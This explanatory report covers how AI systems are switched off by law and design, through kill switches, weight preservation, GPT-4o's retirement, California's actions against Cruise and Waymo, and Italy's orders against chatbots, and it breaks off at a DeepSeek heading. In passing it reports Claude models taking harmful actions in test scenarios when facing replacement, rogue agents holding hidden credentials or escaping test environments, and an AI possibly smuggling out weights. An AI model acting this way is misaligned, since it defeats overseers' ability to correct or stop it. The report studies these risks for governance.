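# Switching off AI systems by law: shutdown, recall and decommissioning as tools of AI governance

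## What it means for an AI system to be off

An AI system is inoperative when it cannot perform its function. Its makers may have designed it to stop, it may have broken, or someone with authority may have required it to stop. Governments now regularly require systems to stop. Regulators have suspended the permits of driverless cars, data protection authorities have blocked chatbots, and in June 2026 two frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline for 18 days. Some legislators in the United States want to require developers to maintain a kill switch, a mechanism kept ready to stop a system quickly, sometimes with a legal power to order its use.

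The idea of an AI kill switch comes from heavy industry. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a Berkeley centre for AI research, made the same comparison in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* He said that a factory has one big switch, while the AI version is still closer to an aspiration.

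An AI service has no single place to put an off switch. At its centre is a trained model, which consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce outputs, which engineers call inference. The organisation that supplies an AI system is its provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a bank or a hospital, is a deployer. Most people use hosted models over a network, with the model running on the computers of a provider or a cloud company, but anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model.

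### Degrees of off

Six terms cover most of what happens when someone takes an AI system out of use. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Term | What happens | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The system stops for a time and stays intact | Lifting the stop |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops supplying the system to anyone new; existing users may keep it | Resuming supply |
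| Disabling | A system already in users' hands stops working where it is | Re-enabling it, if the provider can still reach it |
| Recall | The provider takes back, takes out of service or disables systems already in users' hands | Returning or restoring each one |
| Decommissioning | The system's use ends permanently and by plan, with arrangements for its data, records and dependent services | Rebuilding the service, if anyone kept the weights |
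| Model deletion | Someone destroys the trained model itself | Training a new model, which will not be identical |

The ranking is rough, partly because disabling a system is one way to carry out a recall. The EU AI Act defines both recall and withdrawal. The ranking also describes the technical act better than its consequences. If a suspension lasts long enough, customers rebuild their software around a competitor's model and do not return when the suspension is lifted.

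Ordinary usage is looser. When OpenAI marks a model "deprecated", customers can still use it until an announced date. "Shutdown" means that the model no longer accepts requests through the standard channel for developers. Neither word implies that OpenAI has deleted anything. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for how developers should respond to dangerous incidents, uses "decommissioning" for a much more drastic step that includes destroying the data and systems associated with a model. Anyone reading an order or a company's promise has to check which sense the drafters meant.

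The cause of a stop matters as well as its degree. Some stops are planned. On 11 June 2026, for example, OpenAI told developers that GPT-5 would stop answering requests from their software on 11 December, and named a replacement.

Malfunction is less clear-cut, because a broken language model usually keeps answering, badly, until someone decides that it no longer does its job. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that companies will shut down a faulty model. They add that neither model had been available long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once many applications rely on a model.

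Under external enforcement, the system may still work exactly as before. When California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in 2023, the cars could still drive themselves, but Cruise no longer had permission to let them.

### One request, six places to stop it

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks a chatbot to summarise a claim. The insurer is the deployer, and the chatbot relies on a hosted model. The request goes through an account and an interface to an inference program, which applies the model's weights on chips that draw power. Someone can stop the request at any of these points.

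Feldgoise and colleagues divide the ways of stopping an AI system into intervention levels, which range from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, who need not include the system's developer. Each level also allows intervention actions of different breadth. At the network level, an owner can block a single internet address or sever the connections among many. At the infrastructure level, an owner can shut down anything from one chip to an entire data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues caution that these levels do not correspond exactly to the layers of the technology. Still, the questions of who can carry out a shutdown and how much it would stop apply at every step of the clerk's request.

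The provider's first option is to suspend the insurer's account or revoke the key that identifies the insurer's software, which doesn't affect its other customers. Everyone who relies on that key loses service, including members of the public who use an application the insurer built on the system. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest the reverse, an allowlist of customers who keep access when everyone else loses it. To cut off accounts, the provider has to know which ones matter. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents, systems that take actions over many steps with little supervision. They note that revoking credentials fails if the agent holds some that no human knows about.

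The interface comes next. It may be a website, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests. Here the provider can stop offering a model, limit the number of requests or filter the answers. Network operators can block traffic from outside without the provider's help. If one interface closes while another stays open, the model keeps running for users of the open one. A government trying to close every route from outside would have to reach internet exchanges, data-centre landlords and the carriers that move traffic between networks, and Colgan and colleagues warn that any missed path is a problem.

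Behind the interface, the inference program loads the weights into the chips' memory and computes an answer. The provider can end that program, and so can a cloud company that rents out the machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on models already in use, builds on earlier proposals to treat cloud companies as enforcers because they can do this. Stopping inference everywhere takes down every product built on the model, as well as customised versions. OpenAI, for example, shuts off fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further, on the same day as the base model. Other models on the same machines keep running, and the weights stay in storage. The stop is incomplete if copies run on infrastructure the developer does not control, for instance because it licensed the weights to a firm that hosts them privately.

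Only deleting the weights removes the model itself. Each holder can delete its own copy, and an authority can order a holder to do so, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done. Copies that the order does not cover remain, as do the model's past outputs and whatever people built with them.

The cloud company, data-centre operator or provider that owns the chips can disconnect them, but this also stops everything else running on them, possibly including the work of customers with no connection to the insurer. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that chips could be built to stop unless they received a keep-alive message every minute. Without such a mechanism, an authority has to find the right chips first. That is harder for a model in use than for a model in training, because serving a model takes far less computing power. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that can serve a model are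 more numerous, smaller and less visible.

Cutting the power is the least selective way to switch off an AI system, because it affects everything in the data centre. A utility or grid operator can disconnect a data centre from the grid, but in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running. Even a complete power cut would not erase stored weights. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US federal and state authorities currently have no way to cut power to an escaped system that is both quick and lawful. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court.

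The precise cuts work only if the provider cooperates and the system has stayed where the provider put it, while those that don't require either are slow and disrupt uninvolved parties. How much this matters depends on the emergency. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since it can mean unplugging a cable, and that local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. He called doing the same worldwide almost impossible. He also doubted that companies have the right incentives to use a kill switch, even where building one is easy, because they lose business and competitive position when they shut a system down.

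Feldgoise and colleagues treat a shutdown order as a problem of matching the mechanism to the incident. Officials would need to know where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify that the stop worked. Stopping a malicious customer of a commercial model calls for blocking an address or closing an account. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without the deployer's knowledge may require using several broader mechanisms at once and coordinating among their owners.

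### Why the weights survive

Ending access to a hosted model leaves its weights intact. The machines that run the model load a copy of the weights into memory, and the stored file is unchanged when the program ends. To restore the service, the provider loads the file again and reopens the interface. A shutdown of this kind can therefore last hours or years, and outsiders cannot tell how long the provider intends it to last.

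Once someone has copied a model's weights onto their own machine, the provider can no longer cut off their access, because their requests no longer pass through its accounts, interfaces or servers. The provider can withdraw the file from its website, or change the licence to gain a legal claim against users it can find, but the copies go on working. NIST, the US standards agency, has a voluntary framework that asks organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely. For developers who follow it, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that those who publish their weights, or suffer a leak of them, will "in effect be unable to decommission" the systems that others build with them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

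Some control over open-weight models is still possible. A large model needs substantial hardware, and many people who use one rent that hardware from a cloud company, which can cut them off. Ansari distinguishes safeguards inside a model, which someone can remove by retraining it, from controls on the platform that hosts it, which can persist. Of the twenty mechanisms in the survey, fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none of the twenty is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

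### Two ways to retire a model

GPT-4o shows how gradual a decommissioning can be. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and many users came to prefer its warm, chatty manner to its successors'. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models now offered more control over personality.

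The February date applied to the ordinary menu in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are chatbots configured for a particular purpose. Existing conversations moved to newer models. Developers kept access through the API for much longer, although OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 17 February as the removal date for one version, chatgpt-4o-latest. The original version of May 2024 was scheduled for removal on 23 October, and Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI did shut off older GPT-4 and o1 versions that day.

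In early December 2026, nearly ten months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers can still send requests to two dated versions of the model. OpenAI gave notice on 14 October that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027. This three-month notice is shorter than OpenAI's stated minimum of six months for generally available models, which has an exception for safety or compliance concerns that require a faster timeline. The two versions may keep running after January, since OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

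The users who objected had practical complaints as well as sentimental ones. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 social media posts about the first removal, found expressions of attachment or companionship in 27% of them. Others wrote that they had learned the model's quirks and built work routines around its outputs, and that the replacement made that effort worthless. Paying customers resented losing the choice of their own tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers some 57,000 posts, identifies the handling of the transition as a separate theme. Users judged the notice period, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post, so neither can show how typical they were of GPT-4o's users.

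The campaign's demands shrank over time. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, traces them from "give it back" to "publish the weights" and finally to "at least do not delete them". By then 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model available. OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests about the weights, 凤凰网 reported. A February 2026 petition to release the weights under a research licence had drawn only 472 signatures. The February petition also disputed the 0.1% figure, arguing that ChatGPT had for months switched users to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o. This is a fair objection to treating the figure as a measure of preference, but the figure still measures use. OpenAI also faced lawsuits over the model's warmth, including seven filed together in November 2025, alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users'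 emotions in long conversations.

Anthropic had already promised what those campaigners ended up asking for. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Its reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model, the loss to research and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. Safety was another reason, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, but does not promise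 to act on them.

Storing a model's weights costs little, but keeping the model available is expensive because, according to Anthropic, the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Anthropic has so far made one exception, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such commitment for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the original promise to preserve weights went beyond anything seen at other AI labs, and in October 2026 凤凰网 still cited it as an example for OpenAI to follow.

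Preserving a model's weights also creates a security risk. The essay *On model weight preservation* describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic has to quickly shut down a model with dangerous abilities, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks. Keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. The objection seems right for that case, and the commitment as published contains no exception for it. A promise to keep every retirement reversible suits users and researchers, but a regulator who wants to make sure that a model never runs again needs its retirement to be irreversible.

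An AI system can leave more than its weights behind when it is switched off. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for what remains in the organisation that used the system: records containing its old classifications, procedures designed around its scores, and staff who have lost the habit of judging for themselves. One of Frimpong's examples is an experimental Amazon tool, since abandoned, that rated job applicants from one to five stars and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The idea is plausible, but the Amazon case cannot confirm it because, as Frimpong concedes, nobody outside the company has examined whether the tool's influence lingered in later hiring.

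### The legal forms of a shutdown

Authorities seldom touch the machinery themselves. They order someone else to, and the order can take several legal forms.

An agency that licenses an activity can suspend the licence, as California did with driverless cars. Suspension works quickly, but only where the law already requires a licence, and most software doesn't need one. An authority can issue an interim order whether or not a service is licensed. The order stops the service, or its use of certain data, while the authority investigates, and leaves the system intact in case the provider satisfies the authority's concerns. A final remedy comes at the end of a case, through a judgment or a settlement, and can go as far as requiring the provider to delete the model.

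Two other forms restrict who may have the system. Under a procurement rule, a government stops buying a product or forbids its contractors to use it, while everyone else can keep using it. An export restriction prohibits supply to particular countries or people, but a provider that cannot reliably tell which of its users the restriction covers may have to cut off all of them.

A law can also require that a system be capable of being stopped, a duty that applies before anything has gone wrong and doesn't itself switch anything off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in the summer of 2026, would require certain powerful systems to support throttling, suspension and shutdown. Its revenue threshold of $500 million would probably confine it to the largest developers, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Its sponsors also want the Department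 of Homeland Security to be able to order a company to shut down a model after a loss of control, DW reported in July. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers who want such switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

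## Driverless cars in California: Cruise and Waymo

A driverless car can stop operating by design, because of a malfunction or by order, and California has public records of all three. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to sell rides. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, have both built large driverless taxi services in the state.

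### Stopping by design

Engineers build an automated driving system for particular conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. If the car leaves those conditions or a component fails, the system has to fall back to a state that is safer than driving on, called the minimal risk condition. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the state's current definitions, describes it as "a stable, stopped condition" intended to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A human may bring a partly automated car to this condition, but a driverless car has to be able to reach it alone.

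The definition of a minimal risk condition leaves open where the car stops. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* separately requires applicants for a deployment permit to describe how their cars would stop after a dangerous failure, including by moving clear of active lanes "to the extent practicable". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has argued for years that the industry's technical standard should set a minimum that a stop must meet before it counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

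California has a separate term, "vehicle immobilization", for a driverless car that stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away. Companies must report these events every quarter.

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials have also been able to order driverless cars out of an area. A dispatcher, firefighter or police officer sends the company a message giving the address, intersection or coordinates, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to clear the area. Officials must first notify the company that they want to use the system, and the company then has 30 business days to give them what they need. The same rules require companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and to have remote staff who can immobilise a car or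 move it as an official directs. A company whose cars enter a closed area risks a restriction or suspension of its permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

This is a narrow kind of kill switch. A fire dispatcher can order a city block cleared of driverless cars without approval from the DMV or a judge, but the company still has to carry out the order.

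### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, before those emergency powers took effect, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

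Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to its depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases people had to retrieve the car, which had sometimes parked out of the way. Waymo cautioned that the 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

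SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. It gave more detail than Waymo about the consequences, reporting that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said that staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The fire department had already logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars in 2023, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023).

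A stopped car was therefore itself a hazard. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one car at one junction, but it blocks the streets when hundreds of cars wait for the same group of remote workers. Smith noticed in pictures of the scene that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could have meant freeing particular cars first. A disaster that also cut wireless communications would be worse, since the cars could not receive an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire.

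The DMV's new reports would miss most of an event like this, because a car that waits for a remote worker and then drives on does not count as immobilised, however long it blocked the road. SFCTA counted at least 63 manual retrievals, about 4% of the stops that Waymo logged. The commission's measure would capture more of the event, because it counts any stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first declined to give the commission its figure, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives still would not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars each remote worker looks after.

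Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but cars will also cross more dark junctions without a human check.

The evening also showed that switching off a fleet takes time, because a car, unlike a hosted model, has to be parked out of the way. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves. Stopping them all where they were would have made the jam worse.

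### Cruise loses its permits

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown to officials ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show the whole video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered,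 and that nobody had mentioned the dragging to the officials. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the driverless testing permit the same day. *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) noted that Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The company could request a hearing within five days, and the DMV would have to hold it within 21 days of the request, but the request would not pause the suspension. The police could impound any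 car that Cruise operated under the suspended permit, whereas an authority trying to stop an AI model usually has no comparable physical means of enforcement.

The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies, and it never resumed driverless service in California. Two days after the order, Cruise halted driverless operations across the United States, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and, as programmed for that type of collision, moved the car out of traffic. The car should have stayed where it was, but many of the Waymo cars that stopped in the road during the blackout should have moved. A rule that only requires a car to stop safely leaves the choice between staying in place and moving out of the road to the car's software.

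General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension contributed by taking Cruise off the road while Waymo was expanding, though it was not the only cause. A suspension is in principle the easiest kind of stop to undo, but the service did not survive this one. General Motors moved the technology into its work on driver assistance.

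### Waymo loses the freeways

The rules that California adopted in April 2026 gave the DMV the milder option of restricting a permit by fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours, or requiring a human in the car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the company limits or stops operations before an investigation can finish.

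The DMV used this power on 11 November 2026. Its order bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways under both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that the next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which dated from similar incursions on 18 May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

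Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company said that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it had restricted freeway driving in other markets to "evaluate our performance".

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
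|---|---|---|
| DMV's action | Suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits | Restricted both permits |
| What stopped in California | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
| What continued | Testing with a safety driver | Rides on city streets; freeway testing with a person at the wheel |
| DMV's grounds | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information | Imminent hazard from repeated entry into construction zones |
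| Company's response elsewhere | Stopped driverless operation nationwide | Stopped freeway rides nationwide |
| Way back | Show that it had corrected the deficiencies | Show effective corrective action |
| Result | Driverless service never resumed | No date set for lifting the restriction |

The restriction leaves Waymo with most of its business and a reason to cooperate. Cruise lost its entire driverless operation in the state, so it could no longer gain the driving experience there that might have helped it make a case for returning.

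A restriction of this kind would not have suited the Cruise case. A car can drag someone after a collision on any street, so the DMV could not have removed the danger by barring Cruise's cars from one type of road. A partial restriction also depends on the company honestly reporting which parts of its service are safe, and the DMV had reason to doubt what Cruise told it. Waymo's failures, by contrast, happened on freeways, where cameras recorded them and police officers saw them.

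### Recall by software update

In American vehicle law, a recall begins when a manufacturer or NHTSA finds a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard. The manufacturer reports it to the agency and must fix it free of charge. The owner of an ordinary car takes it to a dealer for a new part, but a robotaxi company usually owns its cars and installs new software, so the cars are not returned to anyone and may stay in service. "Recall" therefore has a looser meaning here than in the EU AI Act, where it always takes the system out of use.

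Waymo's freeway problems show how weak such a recall can be. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. TechCrunch reported that the recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, and in November its cars drove into another closure. Verifying that software will recognise every arrangement of cones and barriers is much harder than checking that a new brake hose is in place.

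A recall can still lead to a shutdown, because California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend any cars under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. At the end of November 2026, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. If that recall concerns the driving system, the DMV has a second legal way to take the affected cars off public roads, including city streets.

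### What "inoperative" means in federal law

The word "inoperative" has a settled meaning in one federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 30122. Under it, manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses may not knowingly "make inoperative" any part of a device or design element that a vehicle has in order to meet a federal safety standard. An airbag that no longer protects people as the standard requires is inoperative, even if the car drives normally. A repair shop may disconnect the airbag during a repair if it reasonably believes that nobody will use the car in that state except to test it. NHTSA can also grant exemptions, for example to businesses that adapt cars for disabled drivers. The ban does not cover owners who alter their own cars.

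No federal standard requires a car to have an automated driving system, so a company can switch one off without breaking the federal rule against disabling required safety equipment. The rule does prohibit installing one in a way that disables required brakes or lights. California builds on this rule by requiring companies to certify that their driving systems do not make federal safety standards inoperative, and by letting the DMV suspend a permit immediately if NHTSA determines that a system has disabled required safety equipment.

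The statute protects safety equipment from being switched off, whereas most of the measures in this report switch systems off. Its definition of "inoperative" is still useful because it refers to a written function, such as the published standard an airbag must meet. Chatbots usually have no published standard of this kind.

### The crashes that a suspension might cause

Taking driverless cars off the road could injure people if human drivers replace them and crash more often. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). On that figure, if ordinary taxis took over all of Waymo's trips, those trips would have between five and six times as many injury crashes.

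This is a strong argument against suspending Waymo's whole service but a weaker one against the freeway restriction. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and paused them the following May, so most of the 270 million miles probably come from city streets. An average over those miles can also hide a specific defect, such as a tendency to drive into lanes where construction crews are working. Crash counts also leave out other harms, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, while a fleet running the same software can fail all at once, as Waymo's did in the blackout.

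The restriction will create some risk of its own, because passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now ride with a human driver, or take a Waymo along city streets, where there are more pedestrians. Nobody has published an estimate of this risk. It is probably small over a few weeks, and it seems worth accepting to find out why an earlier fix failed.

Over many months the balance could change, and the rules do little to make the DMV reconsider. Under the imminent-hazard test, the DMV considers how dangerous the driverless cars are but not what would replace them. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the deficiencies. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction, but it has no deadline for deciding and does not have to estimate the crashes that might happen in the meantime.

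Comparing Cruise's cars with human drivers was harder, because regulators rely on companies for much of the evidence about their cars. The DMV said in its order that the missing footage had hindered its ability to evaluate whether Cruise's cars were safe.

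## National orders against chatbots: Italy's data protection authority and the blocks on Grok

A chatbot needs no permit in the European Union, unlike a driverless taxi service in California, so an authority that wants to stop one has to rely on some other law. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), used data protection law to issue urgent orders against three chatbots, Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, between February 2023 and January 2025. Each order restricted what a company could do with data about people in Italy, but none required anyone to switch off a model.

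### Stopping a service through its data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using information about identifiable people. A chatbot company processes personal data when users sign in and type messages, and usually also when it trains its model on text about people. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing, up to a complete ban. A company banned from processing the data of people in Italy cannot serve them, so the ban blocks the chatbot there while the model keeps running for everyone else.

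Article 58 does not limit this power to emergencies. The Garante can act quickly because its own rules let its president issue an order alone when a case is too urgent to wait for the full board. The order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. No court has to approve the order first, but the company can challenge it afterwards. Disobeying it is a crime under Italian law and can also bring a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

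The GDPR also determines which country's authority may act. If a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on cross-border cases (the "one-stop shop"). If the company has no EU establishment, each national authority can act on its own territory. The Garante treated the companies behind all three chatbots as having no EU establishment.

### Replika

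Replika, made by the American company Luka, generates a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante issued its order on 2 February 2023, after journalists tested the app and reported risks to children. According to the order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. It did not block users who told the chatbot they were minors, and app store reviewers complained of sexual content. The Garante also alleged that the privacy policy failed to explain how Luka used children's data. Luka could not rely on a contract to justify this use, because minors in Italy cannot enter into such a contract. The order also covered adults, partly because Luka had no way to tell them from children.

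Luka blocked access from Italy to both the app and the website. It asked the Garante to lift the limit in March and again in April, and in June it offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend the limit if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to show people an updated privacy policy before they registered, add an age gate, stop rejected minors from immediately trying another birth date, and let users easily exercise their data rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. On 14 July, more than five months after Italians lost access to Replika, Luka reported that it had met all six conditions and would apply the new measures when it reopened the service in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

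Luka also argued that the Dutch authority should handle the case because Luka's only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. The Garante rejected this because Luka had not named the Dutch company and its terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante cited Luka's letter confirming that it had ended Italians' access to Replika as evidence that it had been offering it to them.

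### ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see other users' chat histories and personal information. The Garante's president issued an order against OpenAI ten days later. La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023) reported that the main grounds were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms.

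The remedy did not fit the second ground well, because OpenAI had already trained the model and cutting off users in Italy could not undo that. The Garante did not try to settle the separate question of whether an authority can have a trained model erased.

OpenAI cut off internet addresses in Italy on 31 March. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, complained that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe, so the regulator was under pressure too. OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante published its terms in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). To get the limit suspended, OpenAI had to do seven things by 30 April:

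1. Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, addressed also to people who had never used ChatGPT.
2. Give people in Italy, whether or not they were users, a tool to object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties.
3. Give them a tool to have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, to have their data erased.
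4. Show the notice to new users in Italy before they registered, and to existing users when they first returned.
5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
6. If it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to such training.
7. Ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and exclude those who said they were minors.

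OpenAI also had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for real age verification.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after withdrawing it. The changes were modest and consisted mostly of notices and forms. The age gate relied on the age users typed in, and OpenAI did not have to retrain its model. But people who had never used ChatGPT could now object to OpenAI's use of their data. The changes also reached beyond Italy, since the Garante's announcement of the reopening referred to more rights for European users and non-users.

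### DeepSeek

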